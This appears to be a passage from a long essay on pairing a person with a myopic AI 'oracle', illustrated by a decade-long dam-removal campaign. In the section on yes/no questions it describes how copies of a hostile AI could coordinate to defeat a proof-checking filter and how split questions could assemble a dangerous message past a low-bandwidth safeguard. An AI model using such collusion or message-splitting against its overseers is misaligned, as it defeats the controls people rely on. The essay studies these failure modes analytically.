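This calculation holds only if the votes err independently. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* assumes this in its theory, but notes that particular inputs can trigger strange behaviour in a model and so correlate its errors, which it calls an open problem. It also leaves for later work the steps that require insight, where some uncertainty may remain however many times one asks. Many of the dam campaign's steps require such insight. If the oracle is wrong about how the regulator thinks, ten more samples from it will probably repeat the mistake.

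### When the oracle has seen only experts' situations

An oracle trained to imitate experts faces a further problem, because its training examples come only from situations that experts reached. In the dam campaign, these would be records of well-run campaigns. After one bad step, the woman's campaign no longer resembles any of them, so the oracle has no examples of how to recover. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can then compound, so that the total loss grows with the square of the number of steps.

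The square comes from a short calculation. Let each step be worth one point, and let $\varepsilon$ be the oracle's error rate in situations an expert would reach. The first error happens at step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, every later answer is wrong too, and the pair loses all $T-t+1$ remaining points. The expected loss is therefore at most

$$\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

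With an error rate of $\varepsilon=0.1\%$ per step and 200 steps, the worst-case loss is about 20 points out of 200. If each error lost only its own point, the loss would be 0.2 points. Doubling the campaign to 400 steps doubles the loss from isolated errors but raises the worst case to about 80 points. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this quadratic growth to an inability to get back on track after a mistake.

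The formula may overstate how much real imitators lose. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes two ways to avoid quadratic growth in the loss. One applies where mistakes are recoverable. The paper defines a recoverability parameter as the largest loss that a single wrong step can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If this number stays small as the task gets longer, an oracle can learn to keep the loss to linear growth by asking the expert about situations that its own answers led to. This training still scores only the current answer, so it does not reward the oracle for what happens later.

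The other way is to score training by the logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to each expert step, instead of by the number of wrong steps. Foster and colleagues prove that the imitator's shortfall then also grows linearly with the horizon if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the imitator learns one rule for all steps rather than a separate rule for each. In their tests with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the imitator's normalised shortfall did not grow with the horizon. But human experts vary, and for experts who choose partly at random, growth with the square of the horizon is unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable in a similar sense.

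Errors can also grow faster than quadratically. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with the horizon when an action is a quantity, such as how far to open a sluice. Longer expert demonstrations do not remove the problem.

### A plan made of yes and no

The answers can be much shorter than a step. Suppose a campaign has 40 steps with 8 options at each, which gives $8^{40}=2^{120}$ possible plans, more than $10^{36}$. The woman first asks whether any of them succeeds, and the oracle answers yes. She then asks whether a successful plan begins with one of options 1 to 4, and the oracle answers yes. It answers no for options 1 and 2, which leaves 3 and 4, and then yes for option 3. These three questions settle the first step, since each halves the options. She goes on to the second step, asking only about plans that begin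 with option 3, and after 120 of these questions she has the whole plan.

Computer scientists call this a search-to-decision reduction. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) mentions it as the usual way to get from yes/no problems to problems with long answers. Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) proposes using it on a hostile superintelligence. The AI gives a mathematical proof to an automatic filter, which reports only whether the proof is valid. The user asks for a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the filter reports a valid one. The user then asks for a proof of that length beginning with 0 or, if that fails, with 1, and continues in this way, using up to two questions per bit. The result is the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs the AI could find. The procedure is meant to keep the AI from choosing among valid proofs,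 one of which might contain a threat or a trick.

Each answer in the river example is a single bit, but the right answer to the first question about steps depends on whether any of $2^{119}$ plans succeeds. The oracle has to look 40 steps ahead to answer yes. Limiting the length of answers therefore does not limit how far ahead the oracle looks.

Short answers do limit how much the oracle can add to the pair. Suppose that a person who receives $N$ yes/no answers succeeds with probability $p$. Someone without the oracle could toss $N$ coins instead. The tosses would all match the oracle's answers with probability $2^{-N}$, so this person would succeed with probability at least $2^{-N}p$. The answers can therefore multiply the best unaided chance of success by at most $2^N$. In the measure of optimisation power introduced earlier, the oracle adds at most $N$ bits.

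Ten yes/no answers can therefore raise a campaign's chance of success from one in a million to about one in a thousand at most, which is a real restriction. With 120 answers, the limit has no practical effect, and somebody who asks one question a day gets that many in four months.

The low-bandwidth oracle, a design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, may answer only from a list of safe messages. One way to make the list is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. This guarantee covers each message separately, so it doesn't cover a strategy spread over many messages. If 5 bits are safe and a question has 1,024 possible answers, a user might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. Together, the two replies could form a dangerous 10-bit message.

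Armstrong and O'Rourke accept splitting a question in this way only if somebody can verify each part of the answer before asking for the next. Christiano's filter does something like this for proofs, which a computer can check. But nobody can check the claim that a successful plan to remove a dam begins with the licence, at least until the rest of the plan exists, and perhaps until the dam is gone. So this safeguard is often unavailable for the yes/no questions that build a strategy.

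Christiano withdrew his scheme in a later edit, writing that it "doesn't work at all". Commenters had argued that separate copies of the AI could coordinate without communicating. Each would hold back harmless proofs, and accept punishment for doing so, so that the search ended at a harmful one. This defeats the incentive meant to keep a hostile AI honest. The search still works with any oracle that answers truthfully, including one that has no stake in later answers.

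### Why the person has to keep asking

The woman could put all 120 questions to the oracle in one afternoon and never consult it again. The plan would work if nothing unexpected happened for ten years. Suppose instead that each step can turn out in four ways and that the best next step depends on the outcome. A plan written in advance then needs an entry for every possible history, which over 40 steps comes to $(4^{40}-1)/3$ entries, or about $4\times10^{23}$. If she asks as she goes, she needs answers only for the history that happens, which again takes 120 yes/no questions over 40 steps.

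Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute is now called, made this argument in a comment under the post *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* Size is only part of the difficulty, in his view. The right response to a surprising experiment is often to rethink the whole subject, and a complete plan would have to do that rethinking in advance for every result that might occur. "Do some science and digest the actual results" is a far shorter plan, but it needs somebody or something to do the digesting. Faced with a goal in a chaotic world, he wrote, an oracle can produce four kinds of output:

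1. It finds no plan.
2. It runs out of memory or time.
3. It gives a plan that includes running a reasoner while events unfold.
4. It asks for observations as they come in and returns only the next local action, which people will by default be unable to understand.

An oracle that stops at either of the first two outputs is practically useless. If the plan includes a reasoner, people need to make that reasoner safe. The fourth output is the loop by the river, and Soares argued that calling the system an "oracle" in that case only reassures people who should still be worrying about it.

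Soares wrote that a cure for cancer might be an exception, because an enormous amount of fast trial and error might find one without this much adaptation. His claim that the next action will be hard to understand also depends on the domain. A beginner may not understand a strong chess program's move, but a regulator could confirm the reason given for an instruction like "count the fish below the dam."

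Soares used chess as his example, arguing that an oracle cannot list the moves of a game before it starts because there are too many possible games. One commenter replied that a good coach could write instructions that would beat a weak player at least once, and that an oracle might find a particular expert's weaknesses and write instructions to exploit them. Another commenter, a casual player, disagreed because chess depends on calculating lines and judging positions, which a beginner cannot do quickly from a book. At best, such a book could offer trick openings that the opponent might fall for.

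The dispute narrowed to whether a beginner with a perfect book could beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. If the book's author could predict Carlsen completely, half a page listing the beginner's moves would be enough. Otherwise, the book must rely on forcing lines, in which the opponent has only one sensible reply. Even if Carlsen has a 98% chance of making each expected reply, a line of 40 moves holds only about 45% of the time. He could also leave the book on his first move by playing an unusual reply. One participant still thought that a superintelligence might discover a hundred new principles, each summing up many positions so well that a beginner could apply them, though nobody in the exchange had a way to test this.

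Both sides could agree that advance instructions work to the extent that someone can predict the world or the reader can think. A book of principles still depends on the reader's reasoning, because the reader has to judge which principle applies. A dam campaign is less predictable than a chess game, and its opponents can change the rules, so the woman will have to keep reporting back and asking again for most of the campaign.

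### One consultation and many

Computability theory has exact terms for the difference between asking once and asking repeatedly. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, apply them to systems that combine a person and a machine. Their roles are the reverse of the pair's. A machine runs the procedure, and the human is the "oracle" that it consults. They call a consultation a real query if the possible answers lead to different sets of possible results. They then distinguish three arrangements, here with their example of a route planner and a driver:

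- In trivial monitoring, the machine makes no real queries. It presents one route, and the driver can only accept it or stop the process.
- In endpoint action, the machine makes exactly one real query and outputs the reply unchanged. It presents several routes, and the driver picks one. In computability theory this is a many-one reduction.
- In involved interaction, the machine makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed beforehand. Driver and planner work out the departure time, the type of road and the stops together. This is a Turing reduction.

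Here the person runs the procedure and the AI answers. A client who asks for a ten-year plan and carries it out exactly as written has consulted the AI once, which corresponds to endpoint action. The woman by the river is in an involved interaction, because each question can depend on all the earlier answers and she does not know in advance how many questions she will need to ask.

A questionnaire written in advance lies between the two. Chiodo and colleagues observe that a fixed series of yes/no questions can collapse into one choice from a long list, though a person can answer 20 such questions far more easily than choose among $2^{20}$ (about a million) options. Likewise for the pair, if the world did not change between questions, a long series of them would give the woman nothing that one long answer could not. Repetition gains its practical advantage when the world responds between questions,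 as with the four outcomes per step. The computational classes leave out these responses because they describe only a procedure consulting a source of answers.

The idea of a real query also helps us judge how much an oracle contributes. The woman's question is not a real query if she would take the same course whatever the oracle said, so a campaign of 200 exchanges may contain only a dozen real queries. Chiodo and colleagues add that having many queries lets people inspect the process at many points but makes it harder to trace a failure to any one decision.

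### How composition fails

The simplest failure is greedy content, as with the oracle that recommended road A. "What is the best next step?" can mean the step that looks best by itself or the step that best serves the goal. An oracle that answers in the first sense will lead the pair away from its goal, even if every answer is correct in that sense. Asking more often does not help, because each answer still compares the steps by themselves.

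Lost state is harder to notice. Action values are optimal only if the situation is fully described, and the myopic oracle has only the information in the current question. Suppose a driver has to reach the far side of a round lake, and the roads north and south are equally long. If the driver asks only "I am on the lake road, which way now?", the oracle may answer north one time and south the next, and the car goes back and forth. Each answer is correct for the situation as described. If the driver had given an exact position, the oracle would have kept answering north after the first kilometre in that direction, because the northern route would then be shorter.

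In the dam campaign, the woman might win over the dam's owner or fight the owner at the licence renewal, and either plan might work. If she promises the owner in year two to stay out of court and forgets to tell the oracle, it may recommend a lawsuit in year four, and she ends up having carried out only half of each plan. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* treated the transfer of information at every question as a matter of efficiency, but when a person writes the summaries over ten years, it also affects correctness.

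*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model's step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which picks whichever step has the best score at that moment. It proves that for any such scores that prefer one step to another, there is an environment where following them earns nothing while the best plan earns an arbitrarily large reward. In the road example, this amounts to replacing the cost of 10 with a million. Beam search, which keeps several candidate routes at once, does not remove the problem if it still ranks them by local scores. The theorem concerns scores fixed without regard to what follows, so it does not count against an oracle that reports the action values of the world it is in.

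In the experiments, language models answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts whose links connect related items. An answer might take several moves, such as from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The researchers ensured that a correct path existed and varied only how the model chose its moves. They also built traps, moves that scored well immediately but led to poor regions of the graph. They tested greedy choice, beam search, a short lookahead and their own method, FLARE. FLARE simulates several continuations, uses the results to revise its estimate for the first move, makes only that move and then plans again.

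| Way of choosing moves | Fell into a trap on the first move | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one step at a time | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

All the strategies the researchers compared did equally well when forced to start with a correct move, and all failed when forced to start with the trap. So most of the damage came from committing too early, which fits the arithmetic of irreversible mistakes. On the hardest of the three main question sets, average accuracy rose from 59.8% with greedy choice to 71.8% with FLARE.

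These figures do not show that language models cannot plan. The comparison used 2024 versions of LLaMA 3.1 and GPT-4o, and the greedy condition made them choose by local scores. In another test, on household tasks in a text-based world, a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for FLARE. Training had apparently given the model most of the foresight it needed, much as the chess networks mentioned earlier learn foresight without explicit search.

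A myopic oracle cannot get its foresight in quite the same way. Wang and colleagues describe such reinforcement learning as optimising long-horizon objectives, whereas myopic training gives no credit for later results. The oracle would have to learn from an overseer's approval, from experts or from a search program, or it could search when it answers, as FLARE does. FLARE commits to one move and plans again after making it, so a person could carry out each move and report back. This requires no reward for later results. But every move in the knowledge graph leads exactly where the map shows, while the woman's oracle would have to simulate a regulator.

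## Where the planning is done

If the dam comes down in year nine, something in the loop connected a fish count in the first summer with a licence hearing six years later. The oracle may have made that connection while answering, in the way FLARE plans by simulating several continuations before each move. The people who wrote its training examples may have made it long before. Or the woman may have made it, by asking about the hearing at the right moment and keeping a good record of what she had promised to whom.

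Foresight can therefore come from four places, and we can test each one by replacing that part, holding the rest fixed and measuring how far the results fall.

| Place | In the river campaign | What to replace it with |
|---|---|---|
| The computation that produced the training data | The planning behind earlier campaigns that the oracle learned from | Examples from people or programs that looked less far ahead, followed by a new training run |
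| The computation behind one answer | Whatever the oracle works out about the regulator before it replies | The same oracle with less time to search or reason |
| The choice of what to ask and when | The woman's decision to ask about the licence first | Questions on a fixed list or at random times |
| The notes that carry state between questions | Her record of promises, figures and dates | No notes, or perfect ones |

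A small drop in performance after replacing one part does not prove that the part did no planning. If the oracle and the woman both plan well, replacing either one may change little, even though replacing both would make the campaign fail. It is also hard to replace one part without changing others. *ReHoPER* (2026) describes a method in which a language model plans several intermediate questions ahead, answers one and then plans again. To measure what this planning contributes, the researchers tested one version that fixed its list of questions at the start and another that produced one question at a time. Both versions also changed how the run picked its questions and when it stopped. The researchers therefore say that the comparison tests the planning design as a whole rather than a single mechanism.

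### Planning before anyone asks

Chess offers an almost pure example of planning that is done when the training data is made. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took 10 million games from the website Lichess and labelled them with Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible continuations and plays better than any human. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one copy of the program about 24 years.

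The team then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict these estimates one position at a time. The program uses the network to rate each legal move in the current position, then plays the highest-rated one without any search. Training never rewarded the network for winning a game. It is a myopic oracle that learned approximate action values from a search program.

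In blitz, a fast form of chess, the network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against human opponents, which is grandmaster level. A person who copied its moves would beat strong players using planning that Stockfish did before the game, when it labelled the training data. Memorised positions can't explain the result, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in training.

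The network plays worse than the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data. In a tournament between programs, the network was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711. On this scale, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about 91 points in 100 games. The network's Lichess rating was also 2299 against other programs, but 2895 against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

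One of their experiments comes close to the replacement test for training data. They trained smaller networks on labels that Stockfish produced by searching for 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 seconds per move. Puzzle accuracy was 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% respectively. Searching ten times as long made no visible difference, so accuracy was probably limited by how much a network of that size could learn from the labels. Because the experiment only lengthened the search, it does not show how much worse the networks would play if the labels came from a program that did not search at all.

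The content of the labels mattered more. With the same number of training examples, a network that learned the values of moves was rated about 250 points above one that learned only which move Stockfish ranked best. Ruoss and colleagues think this is largely because the second network was trained only on good moves. A consultant's files have the same shortcoming if they contain the advice clients received but nothing about the options the consultant rejected.

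Stored planning should also lose value when the situation changes. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested this with a similar network trained on Stockfish's best moves. Before training, they removed every position with features that can only arise after a pawn's promotion, such as three white queens. The network still made legal moves in about 97% of such positions. On puzzles with these features, it found the whole solution 54.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% on ordinary puzzles.

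The network did worse in full games under changed conditions. The researchers entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In standard chess it finished third of six. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting back row, it dropped to fifth. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king and Black must capture them all, it came last against a version of Stockfish adapted to the variant, though it won 107 of 500 games. Stockfish searches from the current position, so an unfamiliar start hardly weakens its play.

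On Lichess, however, the same network's rating was almost identical in standard chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). Mészáros and colleagues suspect that human opponents also rely on memorised patterns, and that their play suffers as much as the network's when the starting position is rearranged. This network was far weaker than the one Ruoss and colleagues built, so the size of the drop may not carry over. The comparison suggests that, in the dam case, a change in the licensing law would hurt an oracle trained on old campaigns more than one that works out the consequences of the new law. How much this matters depends on whether the dam's owner also relies on old campaigns.

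### Planning behind a single answer

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found evidence that the network in Leela Chess Zero uses look-ahead as well as shortcuts, such as a habit of attacking two pieces at once. Leela combines a neural network with a search program, and the network learns to match the results of the engine's own searches. They switched the search off and studied the network alone, which processes a position once and proposes a move.

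The researchers took a puzzle and made a second version with one small change to the board that altered the best move. They ran the network on both versions, then copied the internal values for a single square from the changed version into the original run. Copying the values for most squares had little effect, but copying those for the square where the player's following move would land was on average enough to cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. The network was therefore using information about a later move to choose the present one. A simple classifier that read the network's internal values identified that later move with 92% accuracy.

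Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network failed, so their result shows that Leela's network looks ahead in some positions, but not how often. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found look-ahead effects up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves. This seemed to be near the network's limit. The network also evaluated alternative lines. When Cruz disturbed the squares that mattered to one line, the network often switched to the other.

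A network that looks ahead may not play the move it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move Leela's network favoured after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer already favoured the winning move, often a sacrifice, and the last layers replaced it with something safer. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described was still operating in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal values to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Adding enough external search also recovered the winning moves.

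An oracle could fail the woman in the same way, by working out that a bold step would succeed but recommending a cautious one. A weak answer is therefore poor evidence that the oracle did no planning.

A simple way to test how much planning at answer time contributes is to remove the search and leave the networks unchanged. In the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela was rated 2858 with 400 simulations per move, while the better of its two networks was rated 2418 without search. Planning at answer time therefore added about 440 points to what the trained networks achieved alone.

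Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they too can prepare for what comes later. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the first line ended in "grab it", the model's internal features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the second line.

A model could produce the same couplet by improvising and finding a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a test that distinguishes planning from improvising by suppressing the features for "rabbit" and checking whether the line changes. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the line changed, including the words leading up to the rhyme.

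The evidence from other models is more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as planning only if a representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the choice of "an" depends on a word the model has not written yet. Of the open Qwen3 models whose internals they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Suppressing its features for words like "accountant" made the correct "an" less likely. In couplets, even large Qwen3 models did little to prepare the line for the rhyme.

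Ma and Rui (2026) showed in *Where's the Plan?* that such planning is easy to overstate. In the larger models of three open families, they could read the coming rhyme from the model's internal values at the line break. But when they replaced those values with values from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme substantially. In the others, the information at the line break had almost no effect, and the models kept using the last word of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) found planning to be more widespread, with evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models, some with only a billion parameters.

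These rhymes are only about eight tokens ahead, while a licence hearing is much further away. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) measured how many steps of a graph-search problem a model can learn to plan in one forward pass, the run through the network that produces one token. Extra training raised the depth from three steps to four or five for GPT-4o and several open models. GPT-5.4 reached seven after seeing only a few worked examples. This limit on hidden planning within one pass does not apply to an oracle that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, because each token can build on the ones before it.

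A model can still write out reasoning that its answer does not depend on. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the lines of play that language models wrote out before choosing a move. The models wrote out some deep lines, but a strategy that used only the shallow ones predicted their choices best. Human experts, by contrast, play better because they look further ahead.

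Training can affect whether a model's written reasoning matches its choice. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) varied the chess examples used to prepare a small language model for reinforcement learning. Examples that gave only the best move led to strong play, but the model's written reasoning often did not match the move it chose. Examples that gave a whole line of good moves led to about equally strong play and reasoning that matched the move. An oracle that learns from single next steps, as a next-step oracle naturally would, may therefore give good advice with an explanation that has little to do with it.

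### Choosing the question and the moment

The procedure for asking questions can supply foresight that no single answer contains. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes a planner that works this way. At each step, one call to a language model lists a few promising actions. A second model predicts the immediate result of each, and a final call to the first model compares the predictions and picks an action. With five candidates, this takes seven calls. Each prediction covers only one step, and the predictions are compared only because the procedure includes a separate call to do so.

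The woman could do the same by hand if she asked for five possible next steps, asked how the regulator would probably react to each, and compared the replies. If she asked only "What next?", the same oracle might give her the first of those steps.

Asking for one step at a time also has an advantage over asking for a longer plan. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) tested language models on predicting either the next action in a task or the next three. Correctness fell in every model as the number of actions grew, even though the models were given the results of earlier actions.

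The most precise measurements of the effect of choosing *when* to ask come from a study of cheating at chess. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured how much a weak player gains from a few moves suggested by a strong one. Both players were copies of the chess engine Stockfish weakened to a rating of 1500, about the level of a person who is no longer a beginner. The helper was Stockfish at 3190, stronger than the world champion. It could choose a limited number of White's moves, and the weak engine chose the rest. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Each average score covers a million games, with a standard error below 0.001.

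| Help for White | White's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move at a random time | 0.512 |
| Five moves at random times | 0.585 |
| One move, when its immediate gain passed a fixed threshold | 0.656 |
| One move, when helping now beat the expected gain from waiting | 0.705 |
| Two moves, with the same comparison against waiting | 0.822 |

White scores slightly more than half without help because White moves first. One strong move at a random time made almost no difference. Timing mattered more than the number of answers, since five strong moves at random times raised the average by 0.07, while a single well-timed one raised it by 0.19.

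The threshold rule works as follows. Before each of White's moves, the helper simulates ten choices by a player of White's strength, and compares the average position they lead to with the average after its own choices. If the gap exceeds 0.205 points of expected score, the helper steps in. This rule ignores the possibility that a better moment may come later. The stronger rule takes it into account and intervenes at position $s_t$ only if

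$$U(s_t)\ge V_\infty(s_t)+\theta_1$$

Here $U(s_t)$ is the expected improvement in the final result if White plays one strong move now and weak moves afterwards. $V_\infty(s_t)$ is the expected improvement from waiting for the best later moment, and Keren estimated it from 100,000 recorded games. $\theta_1$ is a margin found by trial and error. The rule thus values a strong move by the result expected when a weak player continues the game, whereas the action value $Q^*$ assumes perfect play afterwards.

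This rule still left room for improvement. Keren also had the helper play out two versions of each game, stepping in at the first opportunity in one and waiting for the next in the other, and counted the better result. The average rose from 0.705 to 0.743. More help also continued to improve the results. With the simpler threshold rule, three moves gave 0.838 and four gave 0.907.

Comparing one helper move at a random moment with one at a well-chosen moment is an unusually clean replacement test, because the helper, its strength and the number of moves stay the same and only the timing changes. But the player who receives the help should not get credit for the result, because the strong engine's evaluations determined both when to help and which move to play. The weak player never had to recognise that it needed help, and Keren did not test a version in which it did.

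Picking one moment in a game of 40 moves takes about 5.3 bits of information, and picking one of about 30 legal moves takes about 4.9. By this count, the helper gave White about as much information by choosing when to speak as by choosing what to say.

In the river loop, the oracle answers only when the woman asks. She will ask when she feels stuck, but she may make her worst mistakes when she feels sure. She could get closer to Keren's arrangement by asking whether each planned step is a serious mistake, but she would then have to consult the oracle before every step. The study also used engines in place of people throughout. Keren estimates that human players would score about 0.08 lower with the same help because they waste more of their advantages, so a single well-timed move might give a score of 0.63 instead of 0.71.

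### Notes between questions

The grandmaster-strength chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained sometimes failed to win positions that it rated as completely won. Several moves could all have a rating near 100%, and the network saw only the current board and had no record of its earlier moves. It might therefore begin one way of forcing checkmate, switch to another on the next move and eventually drift into a draw, much like the driver going back and forth by the lake. When the top five moves all had ratings above 99%, the team worked around this by having Stockfish confirm the ratings and choose among the moves. Stockfish's live search made up for the network's lack of memory, and some of the network's Lichess games may have ended with a little of that search.

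In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) ran the replacement test in the other direction. They gave a language-model agent a perfect version of one skill at a time and measured how much its results improved. The improvement shows how much the agent's own version of that skill was limiting it, rather than how much the skill was contributing, which is what a drop after a bad replacement shows.

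They built three small worlds in which a program can always compute the right move:

- In ListWorld, the agent removes items from a list, from left to right, until it matches a target. Each removal changes the position numbers of the items after it, and a wrong removal is final.
- In TreeWorld, it looks for a value in a branching structure that it can uncover only one node at a time.
- In GridWorld, it walks to a goal across a grid with holes, which it can see from the start.

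The researchers could supply three kinds of help before each step. Planning help described an optimal next move as a small task that required no thought about later steps. State tracking gave the agent an accurate summary of the current state, such as what the list now contained. History pruning deleted the record of earlier steps and left only this summary. Most tests used Qwen3 models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters.

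The planning help is practically a perfect next-step oracle, and the agent is its executor. It generally improved results, and clearly did in GridWorld. In ListWorld, however, it barely helped Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, while state tracking helped them a lot. This is likely because an agent that has lost track of the list can't turn even a perfect instruction into the right position number. In TreeWorld, too, state tracking helped most, probably because the agent had to remember which branches it had not yet explored.

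Pruning the history helped the two smaller Qwen3 models and hurt the two larger ones, even though the summary contained everything an optimal player would need. The larger models were apparently getting something useful from the full record. *Agent Planning Benchmark* found a similar division, with most of the open models it tested becoming less accurate as the record of a task grew, while GPT-5 did best partway through.

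A myopic oracle that sees only the present question is always in the pruned condition, so its principal has to write the summary. If the oracle is capable, attaching the whole correspondence may help, and myopic training allows it.

The results also fit the earlier calculation about irreversible mistakes. In some settings the agent almost never finished the task even though more than 60% of its steps were optimal, and this gap was especially large in ListWorld. The three worlds are tiny and the models were no longer the strongest available in 2026, so the ranking of skills should not be applied directly to a political campaign. Rakhsha and colleagues found that the ranking varied even between their own worlds, so anyone who wants to know what limits a particular pair will have to test that pair.

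### The strategist and the follower

In a hypothetical case, two women on neighbouring rivers each want to remove a dam, and they use the same oracle. The first is a strategist who has already removed four dams. She writes the ten-year plan herself and asks the oracle when the licence expires, how much sediment lies behind the dam and what a clause in the regulations means. With a law library and a hydrologist instead of the oracle, she would take longer but produce the same plan, whereas someone without her experience would not produce one.

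The follower knows only that she wants the dam gone. She asks "What next?", does what the answer says, reports the result and asks again. Almost anyone who can follow instructions and describe the outcome could replace her. With a worse oracle, the campaign would quickly go wrong. All the foresight in this pair lies in the oracle's training data and in the computation behind each answer.

The oracle's share, measured as optimisation power, is very different for the two women. Suppose both succeed almost every time with the oracle's help, but without it the strategist would have one chance in two and the follower one in 1,024. The oracle then adds about 1 bit for the strategist and 10 bits for the follower.

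The wording of the human's questions does not reliably show which kind of pair is involved. A human can get the whole plan from the oracle through a series of yes/no questions such as "Does any successful plan begin with the licence?", even though each one sounds like a strategist's request for a fact. Someone who asks "What next?" can still be a strategist if she compares the answer with her own plan and follows it only when it is better.

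The follower also contributes more than her one question, because she chose the goal and writes the notes. She can keep a complete and honest record without foresight, but she has little idea which details matter, because that depends on a plan she has never seen. The strategist knows which details to report because she knows how she intends to use them.

Most pairs will fall somewhere between the two, and a pair can change over the years. A strategist who finds that the oracle's suggestions are consistently better than her own may stop making plans. From outside, the campaign would look the same, and it might even go better. The change would become visible only if somebody replaced the oracle and she could not continue without the original.

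## How much is lost when a person carries out the answers

Even if the oracle is right that the woman should count the fish below the dam, she can still waste the advice. She may have described the river badly to the oracle, calling it "nearly empty" after looking at it once, on a hot afternoon. She may misunderstand the answer and count only the pool at the foot of the dam, when the advice was to count the whole stretch down to the next bridge. She may lack the skill to tell a young salmon from a trout. Or she may do everything correctly but too slowly, finishing in October, a month after the regulator's deadline.

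The pair can achieve as much as an autonomous agent only if little is lost when the person describes the situation, interprets the answer and carries it out, or if the agent loses as much. If the person does each of these correctly nine times out of ten, and the errors are independent, only about 73% of perfect answers become correct steps.

To measure the losses, researchers must compare a model working alone with the same model working through a person. Many studies instead compare people who have a model with people who don't. That comparison shows how much the oracle helps the person, which can be a lot even if the person fails to achieve most of what the oracle could have done alone.

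### Describing the situation and understanding the answer

Bean and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios, some with help from a language model. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, a drop of about 60 percentage points. According to a later version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), people with a model were no better than the control group at choosing where to seek care and were worse at identifying conditions.

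Bean and colleagues traced the gap to participants and models exchanging incomplete information, and to participants having difficulty using the models' suggestions. The percentages do not show how much each problem contributed. The participants were deciding about imagined illnesses, and somebody with real chest pain might describe it better or worse than they did.

Medical training does not reliably close the gap. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians, access to a model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model did well alone. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a much larger trial in Kenya, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients and about half the officers had a model's advice. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the advice and 2.0% without it. After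 adjustment, the odds ratio of 0.77 favoured the model, but the interval of 0.55 to 1.08 included no effect. The trial provides little evidence of how much was lost when officers acted on the model's advice, because failures were too rare to leave much room for improvement and nobody measured what the model would have achieved alone.

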